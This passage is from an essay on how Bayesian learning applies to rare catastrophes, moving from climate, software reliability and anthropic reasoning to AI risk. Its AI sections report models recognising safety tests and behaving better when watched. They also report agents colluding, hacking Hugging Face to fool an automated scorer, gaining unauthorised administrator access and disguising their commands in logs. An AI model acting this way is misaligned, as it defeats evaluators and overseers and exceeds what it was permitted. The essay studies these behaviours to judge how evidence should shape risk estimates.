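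In Bauer and colleagues' simulations, the range for equilibrium sensitivity in 2050 is 40% to 109% of its original width, depending on the true sensitivity. In the worst case, the learner is slightly more uncertain after thirty years of good observations than at the start.

Something similar happened in the real assessments. The IPCC's 2007 report put the likely range at 2–4.5°C, and its 2013 report lowered the bottom back to 1.5°C, partly because studies of recent temperatures pointed to low sensitivities. Sherwood and colleagues later described some estimates from the temperature record as biased, because those estimates relied on oversimplified accounts of the planet's energy balance. If that is right, the new evidence in 2013 widened the range in the wrong direction.

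Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) use the term "negative learning" for cases where new information moves scientific beliefs away from the truth. In one of their examples, improved calculations in the early 1980s repeatedly lowered the estimate of how much ozone the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica. The calculations had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, so refining the rest of the chemistry had made scientists more confident in a wrong answer.

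Kelly and Tan's planner could make the same kind of mistake with aerosols. In the ten-year illustration, the temperature is held at 0.8°C and greenhouse gases are up by about a third. Suppose that the true sensitivity is 4.26°C, that aerosols cancel about a quarter of the greenhouse heating, and that the planner does not know aerosols exist. Each year's temperature is then, on average, exactly what the planner would expect if the sensitivity were 2.76°C and there were no aerosols.

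The planner already believes that the sensitivity is about 2.76°C, so the observations match its predictions. It rejects the true value with 99% confidence in the sixth year and 99.9% in the eleventh. Its range narrows exactly as it would if the planner were right, and more years of similar observations only make it more certain. It would begin to detect the error if the aerosols changed, for example if new clean-air laws removed them and the planet warmed faster than the planner had predicted.

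## Learning from catastrophes that have not happened

Kelly and Tan's planner observes a new temperature every year, but someone estimating the yearly chance of a global nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption usually observes only another year without one. Weitzman's claim that people learn slowly about rare disasters applies most directly to these risks, because a quiet year provides no smaller version of the disaster to measure. A long run of quiet years does provide some information, but only to someone who survives it.

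### Updating on quiet years

Suppose a catastrophe has an unknown but constant hazard rate, r, per year. The probability that it does not happen in t years is then e^(−r·t).

A convenient prior for r is the gamma distribution, which depends on two numbers, a and b:

prior density of r ∝ r^(a−1) × e^(−b·r)

Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². To update on t quiet years, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−r·t):

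posterior density of r ∝ r^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)·r)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so its mean is:

expected hazard after t quiet years = a/(b + t)

The prior works like a record of *a* catastrophes in *b* years. Each year without a catastrophe adds one year to that record and leaves the number of catastrophes unchanged, so the expected hazard has halved when *t* equals *b*.

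Two learners can therefore start with the same expected hazard and learn at very different speeds.

| | a = 1, b = 100 | a = 0.1, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hazard per year | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| Chance that the rate is above 5% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Share of the expected hazard from rates above 5% | 4% | 65% |
| Quiet years needed to halve the expected hazard | 100 | 10 |
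| Chance that the catastrophe comes first | 50% | 7% |

The second learner is much less certain. She thinks the activity is probably almost harmless but may be extremely dangerous, and the small chance of extreme danger accounts for most of her expected hazard. Ten years without a catastrophe are fairly good evidence against extreme danger, because at a rate of 20% a year the chance of getting through them would be only 14%. The first learner worries mainly about rates of 1% or 2%, at which ten such years are likely, so she learns little from them.

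While no catastrophe occurs, the expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the learner's belief about r. The first year without a catastrophe lowers the first learner's expected hazard by about 0.01 percentage points and the second learner's by about 0.09.

### The price of learning by surviving

A learner cannot count on the quiet years that she needs. To find the chance of t quiet years, she averages e^(−r·t) over her prior, which gives:

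chance of t quiet years = (b/(b + t))^a

When t equals b, this probability is 2^(−a), so the chance that the catastrophe strikes before the expected hazard has halved is 1 − 2^(−a). That chance is 50% for the first learner and 7% for the second.

The chance that the catastrophe happens before the learner can halve her expected hazard depends on a but not on b. A learner with a = 1 and b = 10 starts with an expected hazard of 10% a year and needs only ten quiet years to halve it, but she also has a 50% chance of meeting the catastrophe first. Larger reductions carry more risk. The chance of catastrophe before the expected hazard falls to a tenth of its starting value is 90% for a learner with a = 1 and 21% for one with a = 0.1.

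If the catastrophe happened almost immediately, the second learner's expected hazard would jump from 1% to 11%. This rare jump balances the small declines in years without a catastrophe, as the martingale property of beliefs requires, although some catastrophes would leave no one alive to update the estimate.

If the hazard comes from an activity, people can learn from quiet years only while they continue the activity. Once they stop, quiet years are certain whatever the value of r, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the expected hazard does not change. Running ten identical plants for a year gives as much evidence as running one for ten years, but it also carries the same risk. People can avoid that risk only by finding evidence elsewhere, for instance by testing the system where a failure would harm nobody.

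### The rule of three

Both learners' conclusions depend on their priors. A rule of thumb in statistics avoids this by rejecting failure rates that would make a record without failures unlikely. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, one can reject any failure probability above 3/n with 95% confidence.

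Eighty quiet years therefore rule out a hazard rate above about 4% a year. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% a year would take 3,000 quiet years. Ten quiet years rule out only rates above about 30% a year, but they halved the second learner's expected hazard. Most of her reassurance came from her prior, which already made moderate rates improbable, so ten quiet years justify relaxing only if she had good reason for that prior.

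Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t0 hours without failure is:

t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs.

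### Software that must almost never fail

These limits matter in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini. But an observer who starts with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to another billion hours without failure. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the aircraft meets the requirement would take about three times as long.

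In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how much testing many copies of a system at once would help. Their example system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With ten thousand copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

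Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, removing the first few bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If progress continued at the same rate per bug, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because they cause failures less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

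A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results are weaker evidence about the repaired program. Engineers have to watch it run without failure for a long time to regain their confidence, and any tests they run are useful only if they resemble real use. Other hazards change too, and years without a catastrophe are evidence about future risk only if future conditions resemble those years.

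Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But confirming independence at that level requires testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

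Testing can work for a system that rarely has to act and takes little time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

Some software has proved extremely reliable, but the evidence came from using very many copies. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A company's good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it may appear. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets, and the observer began with no view of its development method, the chance that the next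 one will fail is still one in twelve.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Assuming the worst about the rest of the prior

If testing alone cannot provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from a prior. Engineers can rarely defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates, but they may be able to defend a single claim, such as 90% confidence that a simple program has no dangerous fault. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a claim and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) establishes bounds of this type on the probability that a system fails when called upon.

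A simple calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates the idea. The engineer is 90% sure that the program never fails dangerously. The other 10% of her probability could lie at any failure rate, x. After t hours without a failure, her expected failure rate is:

0.1·x·e^(−x·t) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−x·t))

The worst value of x is close to 1/t, because a much higher value would almost certainly have made the program fail already, and a much lower one would add little danger. After 1,000 hours of testing, that value gives an expected rate of about 4 failures per 100,000 hours, compared with 100 for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer.

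The engineer's partial belief lowers the calculated risk after the same test by a factor of about 25, and she did not have to invent the rest of her prior. But that risk is still about 40,000 times the aviation limit. To meet the limit after 1,000 hours, she would need an initial doubt of no more than about three in a million. The method helps with modest targets, but for the most demanding ones she must be almost certain before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini draw the same conclusion from their own example, and add that such strong beliefs need a scientific basis.

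Mathematical proof could supply part of that basis, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world.

### Why the carbon price keeps rising

*Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) applies this kind of learning to climate damage. The planner in its model knows how much the planet will warm but not whether warming will ever trigger a large, permanent economic loss. The planner initially puts the probability that it will at 80%. If it will, the loss has an 8% chance of starting in each decade, and once it has started, a doubling of carbon dioxide reduces output by about 10.7%.

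Let μ0 be the initial belief. After n quiet decades, Bayes' rule gives:

belief = μ0·0.92^n / (μ0·0.92^n + 1 − μ0)

The belief falls slowly because a quiet century is not very surprising even if the danger is real. The probability of a quiet century is 43% if the danger is real and 100% if it is not, so observing one lowers the belief only from 80% to about 64%.

The best carbon price before any loss occurs is proportional to this belief times world income. The table gives their results for a world in which the damage never occurs.

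| Year | Belief that damage will come | World income (trillion euros a year) | Carbon price (euros per tonne of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 79% | 78 | 14 |
| 2050 | 74% | 146 | 25 |
| 2100 | 65% | 304 | 46 |
| 2150 | 55% | 510 | 67 |
| 2200 | 45% | 703 | 76 |

The price keeps rising because, in this model, a given amount of warming destroys a fixed share of output, so the loss in euros grows with the economy. Between 2020 and 2100, income almost quadruples while the belief falls by less than a fifth. The price begins to decline only after nearly 200 years without a catastrophe. Gerlagh and Liski calculate that the belief would have to halve by 2050 to keep the price at its initial level, which would require learning about four times as fast.

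Learning does lower the price relative to income, by about 40% between 2020 and 2200. A planner who already knew that damage would be moderate would raise the price in step with income throughout. The two prices stay within 13% of each other until 2100, but their initial levels match only because Gerlagh and Liski assume that the uncertain loss is four times a standard estimate of climate damage. They call the size of the potential loss "pure speculation".

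The table also leaves out the cases in which the damage occurs. Under the planner's starting beliefs, the chance of damage within a century is 45%. The expected hazard halves after about 215 years without damage, and there is a two-in-three chance that the damage occurs before then. That chance is higher than for either gamma learner, mainly because the planner starts out so confident that the danger is real.

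In another version of the model, damage can start only above some temperature. Decades without damage below that temperature provide no information, so the belief does not fall. Meanwhile, the possible damage gets closer, and the best price rises faster than income. If the threshold is above 1°C of warming, a government can't infer from the absence of damage at 1°C that damage is less likely at higher temperatures.

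### The anthropic shadow

Anyone who looks back on a record without catastrophes has survived the period it covers, and people can find traces only of disasters that left someone to look for them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes historical records misleading about disasters that could have wiped out humanity or its ancestors.

In their simplest example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring during a million years of human evolution, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them and leaves survivors on 50. The other 500 have no eruption, so 550 planets still have people. Only 9% of those planets have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. If P is the chance of the eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the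 apparent one by a factor of:

(1 − P + P·Q) / Q

Here the factor is 5.5. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history then provides no basis for confidence. They apply this to the fear that a particle collider might trigger a vacuum collapse that destroys the Earth. An earlier paper by Hut and Rees had argued that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived more energetic cosmic-ray collisions for 4.5 billion years, but nobody could have observed any other outcome.

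The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that a Bayesian who learns from a quiet record will be overconfident. Suppose she is deciding whether the chance of an eruption was 50% or 5%, she would have had a 10% chance of surviving one, and geologists find no trace of one. The probability that she survives and finds a quiet record is 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.53. If she takes her survival as given, the probabilities of a quiet record are 91% and 99.5%, and the ratio is 0.91. The anthropic shadow therefore removes most of the evidence only if she does not count her survival as evidence.

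There is a good case for counting survival as evidence. If every shot from a firing squad misses a prisoner, he has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, because his survival was much more probable if they did. This is true even though he could not have observed his own death. By the same reasoning, people who were alive when a hazard began, and had an estimate of its size, should lower that estimate because they have survived, as the gamma update does.

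The more general model by Ćirković and colleagues supports this reply. In it, a disaster has the same unknown chance of occurring on each of several occasions, and every disaster has some unknown chance of being lethal. Given the number of past disasters, the chance of having survived them depends only on how lethal disasters are. So if the learner's priors for frequency and lethality are independent, her estimate of the frequency is the same as it would be without a selection effect.

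The objection is weaker for hazards older than humanity, because nobody held a prior before the risk began. If the danger varies from planet to planet, most observers live on safe planets, so surviving is still evidence of safety. But if a law of physics sets the same rate everywhere, observers will see a past without catastrophe whatever that rate is, as long as some planets survive. Philosophers disagree about whether we are more likely to live in a safer universe because it would contain more observers, and how strong the anthropic shadow is depends on the answer.

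Even where survival counts as evidence, people and governments that survive in a dangerous world will tend to underestimate the danger. A Bayesian's beliefs are right on average only across all the worlds she thought possible, including those with no survivors.

The effect is also smaller for less lethal disasters. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the eruption, the factor would be 1.06 instead of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues limit the problem to hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its predecessors. The hazards must also be quite uncertain, with frequency estimates based mainly on records from Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids directly and study exploding stars in other galaxies, both of which would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived.

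Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's relatively late formation to estimate how often planets are destroyed. If planets were destroyed often, few that formed as late as the Earth would last long enough to produce observers, so most observers would live on older planets. Ćirković and colleagues report that this reasoning puts the rate of vacuum collapse in our galaxy below one in a billion per year.

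### Near misses and smaller disasters

Near misses also provide evidence that people survive to learn from. They happen more often than catastrophes, so people can learn their rate much sooner. However, counting near misses is not enough to estimate how often they will turn into catastrophes.

Suppose an activity has produced 30 near misses in 60 years and no catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is below about 10%. At one near miss every two years, the hazard rate is then below about 5% a year. Applying the rule directly to the 60 years without a catastrophe gives the same bound, 3/60 or 5% a year, so counting the near misses does not tighten it.

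Near misses become useful when people know something about the remaining safeguards. Suppose there is one near miss every two years, each becomes a catastrophe only if two further safeguards fail, and drills show that each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail together one time in a hundred, and the hazard rate is 0.5% a year. If they always fail together, it is 5%. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with voting programs, and thirty near misses are too few to show whether the failures are independent. Investigators can sometimes learn more by finding out why a safeguard held, since one that stopped the accident as designed is more reassuring than one that worked by luck.

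The absence of near misses can be much stronger evidence than the absence of catastrophes. Suppose a dangerous version of an activity would cause a catastrophe once a century and a near miss once a year, while a safe version would cause no catastrophes and one near miss a decade. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds that the activity is dangerous by only about 10%, while ten years without a near miss would lower them by a factor of about 8,000. Ten near misses in that decade would make the dangerous version overwhelmingly likely, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

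A lack of near misses is evidence of low risk only if the catastrophe normally has precursors and people detect and report them. If the catastrophe can also strike without warning, a lack of near misses is no evidence about that part of the risk.

Smaller disasters can also help estimate the risk of larger ones, subject to similar conditions. Ćirković and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of giant asteroid impacts from smaller craters and comparing the pattern with that on other bodies in the solar system. They caution that it is unclear where such an extrapolation should start. Extrapolation is more plausible for asteroids, whose impacts differ mainly in size, than for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events, rather than because some measurable stress has become too great. Many minor software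 failures or AI incidents may therefore reveal little about a major one unless they share a cause with it.

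## What evidence reveals about the probability of AI catastrophe

For advanced AI, the catastrophic parameter is the probability that a given path of development ends in irreversible disaster. The path includes how fast companies build more capable systems and what precautions they take, so changing policy changes the parameter. Nobody has measured how long it would take to learn this probability. Climate economists can calculate learning times because an equation connects climate sensitivity to each year's temperature, but no agreed equation connects the danger of AI to anything people can observe today. One can still ask how much more probable each piece of evidence would be on a dangerous path than on a safe one.

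### What a passed safety test is worth

Suppose an inspector thinks a new AI system has a 10% chance of being unsafe. She uses a test that 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and lowers her probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 8.6%. A failure has a ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and would raise it to 31%. But the system has a 93.5% chance of passing, so she will usually learn little.

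She can learn much more from several tests if their results are independent, because she can then multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten passes lower her belief to about 2%, and another eighteen lower it below 0.1%. If the ten tests share one blind spot and always give the same result, the last nine add no information and her belief stays at 8.6%.

An unsafe system that can recognise a test creates this kind of blind spot. The next table assumes that such a system behaves exactly like a safe one whenever it recognises a test, and that the tests are otherwise independent.

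| Share of tests the unsafe system recognises | Its chance of passing a test | Belief in danger after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Half | 87.5% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Three quarters | 91% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| All | 95% | 10% | 10% |

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported an attempt to train models out of covert behaviour, such as withholding information. In one model, o3, the training cut the rate of such behaviour in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and recognising a test made covert behaviour less likely. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

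Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that leading models can often recognise tests, and warn that the results lose validity if models then behave differently. Their benchmark also measures how easily models can detect each test, so an inspector could use it to give more weight to tests that models rarely recognise.

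A safe system would pass a safety test whether or not it recognised the test. The likelihood ratio for a pass approaches 1, making the pass uninformative, only if unsafe systems behave better when they recognise a test. Recognition rates therefore show how uninformative a pass might be, but determining how uninformative it is also requires measuring how much recognition changes unsafe systems' behaviour.

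Companies can also weaken a test by training systems to pass it. Suppose that ten of a hundred systems are unsafe, that a test catches eight of them, and that every safe system passes. If the company discards the eight, two of the remaining 92 systems, about 2%, are unsafe. If it instead retrains the eight until they pass, and half of these repairs only hide the fault, all hundred systems pass but six are unsafe. An inspector who didn't know about the retraining would still estimate that about 2% are unsafe.

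The forum post *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* makes a similar argument about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If developers remove only the misalignment they notice, what remains will probably be the hardest to detect. For the same reason, Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has praised OpenAI for not training its models against a detector that reads their reasoning. Such training might produce models that conceal their reasoning, and investigators would then lose some of their best evidence.

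### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, which tests hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, some agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own computers.

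How much such an intrusion should change anyone's belief in catastrophe depends on how probable it would have been on a safe path. Suppose two observers both start at 10% and think a dangerous path had a 90% chance of producing such an intrusion by now. One thinks careless testing gave a safe path a 60% chance of producing one too, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and her belief rises to 14%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so the ratio is 9 and her belief rises to 50%.

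The computer scientist Cal Newport's view is closer to the first observer's. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, he argues that language models often produce strange plans, that ExploitGym lets agents carry out such plans without human oversight, and that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly. On this view, the break-in is evidence of sloppy testing and shows nothing surprising about AI.

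But sloppy testing is part of how AI is being developed. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a breakaway hacking incident and was using increasingly aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic. If competition makes companies careless with dangerous systems, the intrusion is evidence that this way of developing AI is dangerous, even if the agents did nothing unexpected.

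Scott Alexander was also unsurprised, but for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that companies train agents to succeed at tasks, so we should expect them to pursue success in ways nobody intended. AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become very good at hacking. He considered the incident a textbook case of misalignment, but he had expected something like it and saw little reason to change his mind.

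Bayes' rule limits how much an expected event can raise a belief:

new belief ≤ old belief / probability given to the event beforehand

Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and the probability of such an intrusion at 90% can raise her estimate of catastrophe to at most 33% after the intrusion happens. If she had given the intrusion only a 10% chance, and thought it far more likely on a dangerous path than on a safe one, her estimate could rise much further. A small update can therefore come from someone who was already worried, as Alexander was, or from someone who thinks the intrusion would happen on a safe path too, as Newport does.

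Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, found the attack far more severe than she had expected when she began studying it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for the answers to their tasks. She had not expected the scale of the attack, the volume of messages, the agents' actual aim, or their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She also had not expected them to tamper with the records of their own actions. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover.

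Newport and Alexander wrote before METR published these findings, so the three disagree partly because they had different evidence. Newport's explanation accounts for the agents' escape better than for what they did together afterwards. Cotra's "halfway" is a personal impression, though, and nobody has a scale to check it against.

Some of the activity was also missing from METR's data, and the investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long records. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands. The disguises they found were small in scale, but a harmless-looking record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if agents can alter it.

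### What the intrusion is evidence about

The size of the update also depends on the claim. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called the attack clear evidence that society does not know how to build such agents fully safely. Others went further and concluded that current methods of training models to behave well do not work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called that inference invalid. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. If he is right, the attack was about equally likely whether or not the training works, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. Alexander replied that this was reasonable but still a guess. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident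 Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Even clear evidence of misalignment is only partial evidence of catastrophe, because a misaligned system may be too weak to do great harm or people may stop it in time. Ignoring other causes, the probability is:

chance of catastrophe = chance of misalignment × chance of catastrophe if misaligned

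Suppose an observer puts the first factor at 50% and the second at 10%, for an overall probability of 5%. If the incident raises only the first factor, to 90%, the overall probability rises to 9%. If it also raises the second to 20%, the overall probability rises to 18%.

*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* argues that the incident may affect both factors. One of its authors had doubted that AI systems would adopt a strategy very different from anything their training had rewarded, even one that served their aims. OpenAI's training had presumably never rewarded breaking into another company, yet the agents did it. The authors concede that the agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking was less of a departure than it would have been elsewhere.

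They are somewhat reassured that the agents seemed to want a high score on the task in front of them and did not appear to share a hidden long-term plan. They consider this less dangerous than deliberate long-term deception, though still a serious threat in more capable systems. They also expect more warnings, since agents of this kind care little about getting caught afterwards. Cotra is less confident that another warning as clear as this one will come in time, because later agents may hide their tracks better and companies may play down what they find. This disagreement affects how fast people can learn about the risk, because if she is right, a future lack of incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

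The disclosed damage from the intrusion was limited. Some commentators found this reassuring, but Alexander objects that a growing danger usually causes small harms first. A mild first incident is likely whether AI is on a safe or a dangerous path, so its mildness should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who rejected the evidence altogether. Some called the attack a marketing stunt, while others said that the models have no intentions and merely imitate stories about hackers. The marketing theory fits the facts badly, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. If the theory were true, the announcement would be weaker evidence of danger, since a company might make it however safe its systems were. The other objections concern why the agents acted as they did,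 but an attack does the same damage whether the attacker has intentions or copies a story.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. To estimate a rate from this count, one would also need to know how many times agents had run and how many incidents went unnoticed. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Doing so would help show whether the causes of these incidents could also lead to something worse.

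### A parameter that keeps changing

Kelly and Tan's planner could use every past temperature because climate sensitivity stayed the same. Each generation of AI is a new system, so evidence about one model applies only partly to the next. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was normal and that people had done it for years. He thought the change was in the models' capability.

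A simple illustration shows what this does to learning. Suppose the danger of each generation has a score, which changes by a random amount with variance Q from one generation to the next. The learner tests each generation once, and the errors in her tests have variance R. Let V be her variance after a round of tests. When the next generation arrives it rises to V + Q, and the new tests then add a precision of 1/R. Eventually, each round of tests removes exactly as much uncertainty as each new generation adds:

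1/V = 1/(V + Q) + 1/R

V = [−Q + √(Q² + 4QR)] / 2

The table uses a test variance of 4. None of the numbers is an estimate for real AI.

| Variance of the change between generations (Q) | Lasting variance after testing (V) | Variance when the next generation arrives (V + Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 2.47 | 6.47 |

If the danger never changed, a hundred rounds of tests would cut the variance to about 0.04. If the danger instead changes between generations with a variance Q of 1, the variance of the learner's estimate never falls below 1.56, however long she continues. The newest tests then have a weight of 39% in her estimate, and those from five generations earlier only 3%.

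Cutting the test variance from 4 to 1 lowers the lasting variance from 1.56 to 0.62, a reduction of 60%, compared with 75% if the parameter were fixed. If the test variance stays at 4, testing only every second generation raises the lasting variance from 1.56 to 2.

The formula assumes that danger is as likely to fall as to rise. If danger instead rises by one unit each generation and the learner is unaware of the trend, her estimate will eventually stay about 1.6 units too low. Tests may also become noisier as models improve. *AI #185*, a commentary on AI news, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that capabilities are developing rapidly, alignment is not keeping pace and people's ability to monitor models is eroding fast. In the illustration, doubling the test variance to 8 raises the lasting variance to 2.4.

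### How much a belief should move

Researchers can also check whether people's beliefs about AI risk move as a Bayesian's would. Augenblick and Rabin provide a way to do this with the equality described earlier, between the expected squared change in a belief and the expected fall in uncertainty. Let p be the belief now and q the belief after the next piece of evidence. The average of q must equal p, so with E for an average:

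expected fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − (E[q] − E[q²]) = E[q²] − p² = E[(q − p)²]

The same equality holds for any series of updates if one adds up the squared changes. Since uncertainty cannot fall below zero, the starting uncertainty is the most movement a Bayesian can expect in total. A person who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09. If her belief goes back and forth between 10% and 15% every month, each change adds 0.0025, and the changes add up to 0.09 in three years. After ten years her belief would have moved more than three times as much as a Bayesian should expect without her becoming any more certain, so she is probably reacting to noise.

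A belief can also move too little. Someone who goes from 50% to 1% in 49 equal steps has a total squared change of only 0.005, although her uncertainty falls by 0.24. This makes sense only if she could have seen something along the way that would have sharply raised her belief, as with a hazard that might have struck at any time. A single person's record is weak evidence, because a Bayesian may happen to see unusual evidence. This comparison becomes useful with many people or many questions.

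*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true for AI, people will make too much of each passed safety test and each minor mishap, and too little of evidence that clearly distinguishes a safe path from a dangerous one.

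### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect people's beliefs about catastrophic risks and see whether argument would change them. According to Hadshar and the institute, 169 people made forecasts and discussed them in four stages from June to October. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts.

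The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI causing each event before 2100.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with sharply different views, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The concerned group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

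The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Theoretical arguments generally did not persuade the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. The Hugging Face attack comes close to such a demonstration, though a few days of unauthorised hacking is not the same as surviving independently.

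In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for informative questions by interviewing AI experts and superforecasters about which near-term events would most change their estimates. Other superforecasters then judged how informative each question was about human extinction. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Metaculus (2024), also under the title *Conditional Trees*, invites the public to forecast extinction together with the four most informative indicators.

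Even the answer to a good forecasting question may resolve little uncertainty about AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She thinks some other event has a 20% chance of happening, and she would raise her estimate to 18% if it happened and lower it to 8% if it did not. The expected squared change in her estimate is 0.0016, so she expects learning the answer to remove less than 2% of her uncertainty, measured as variance.

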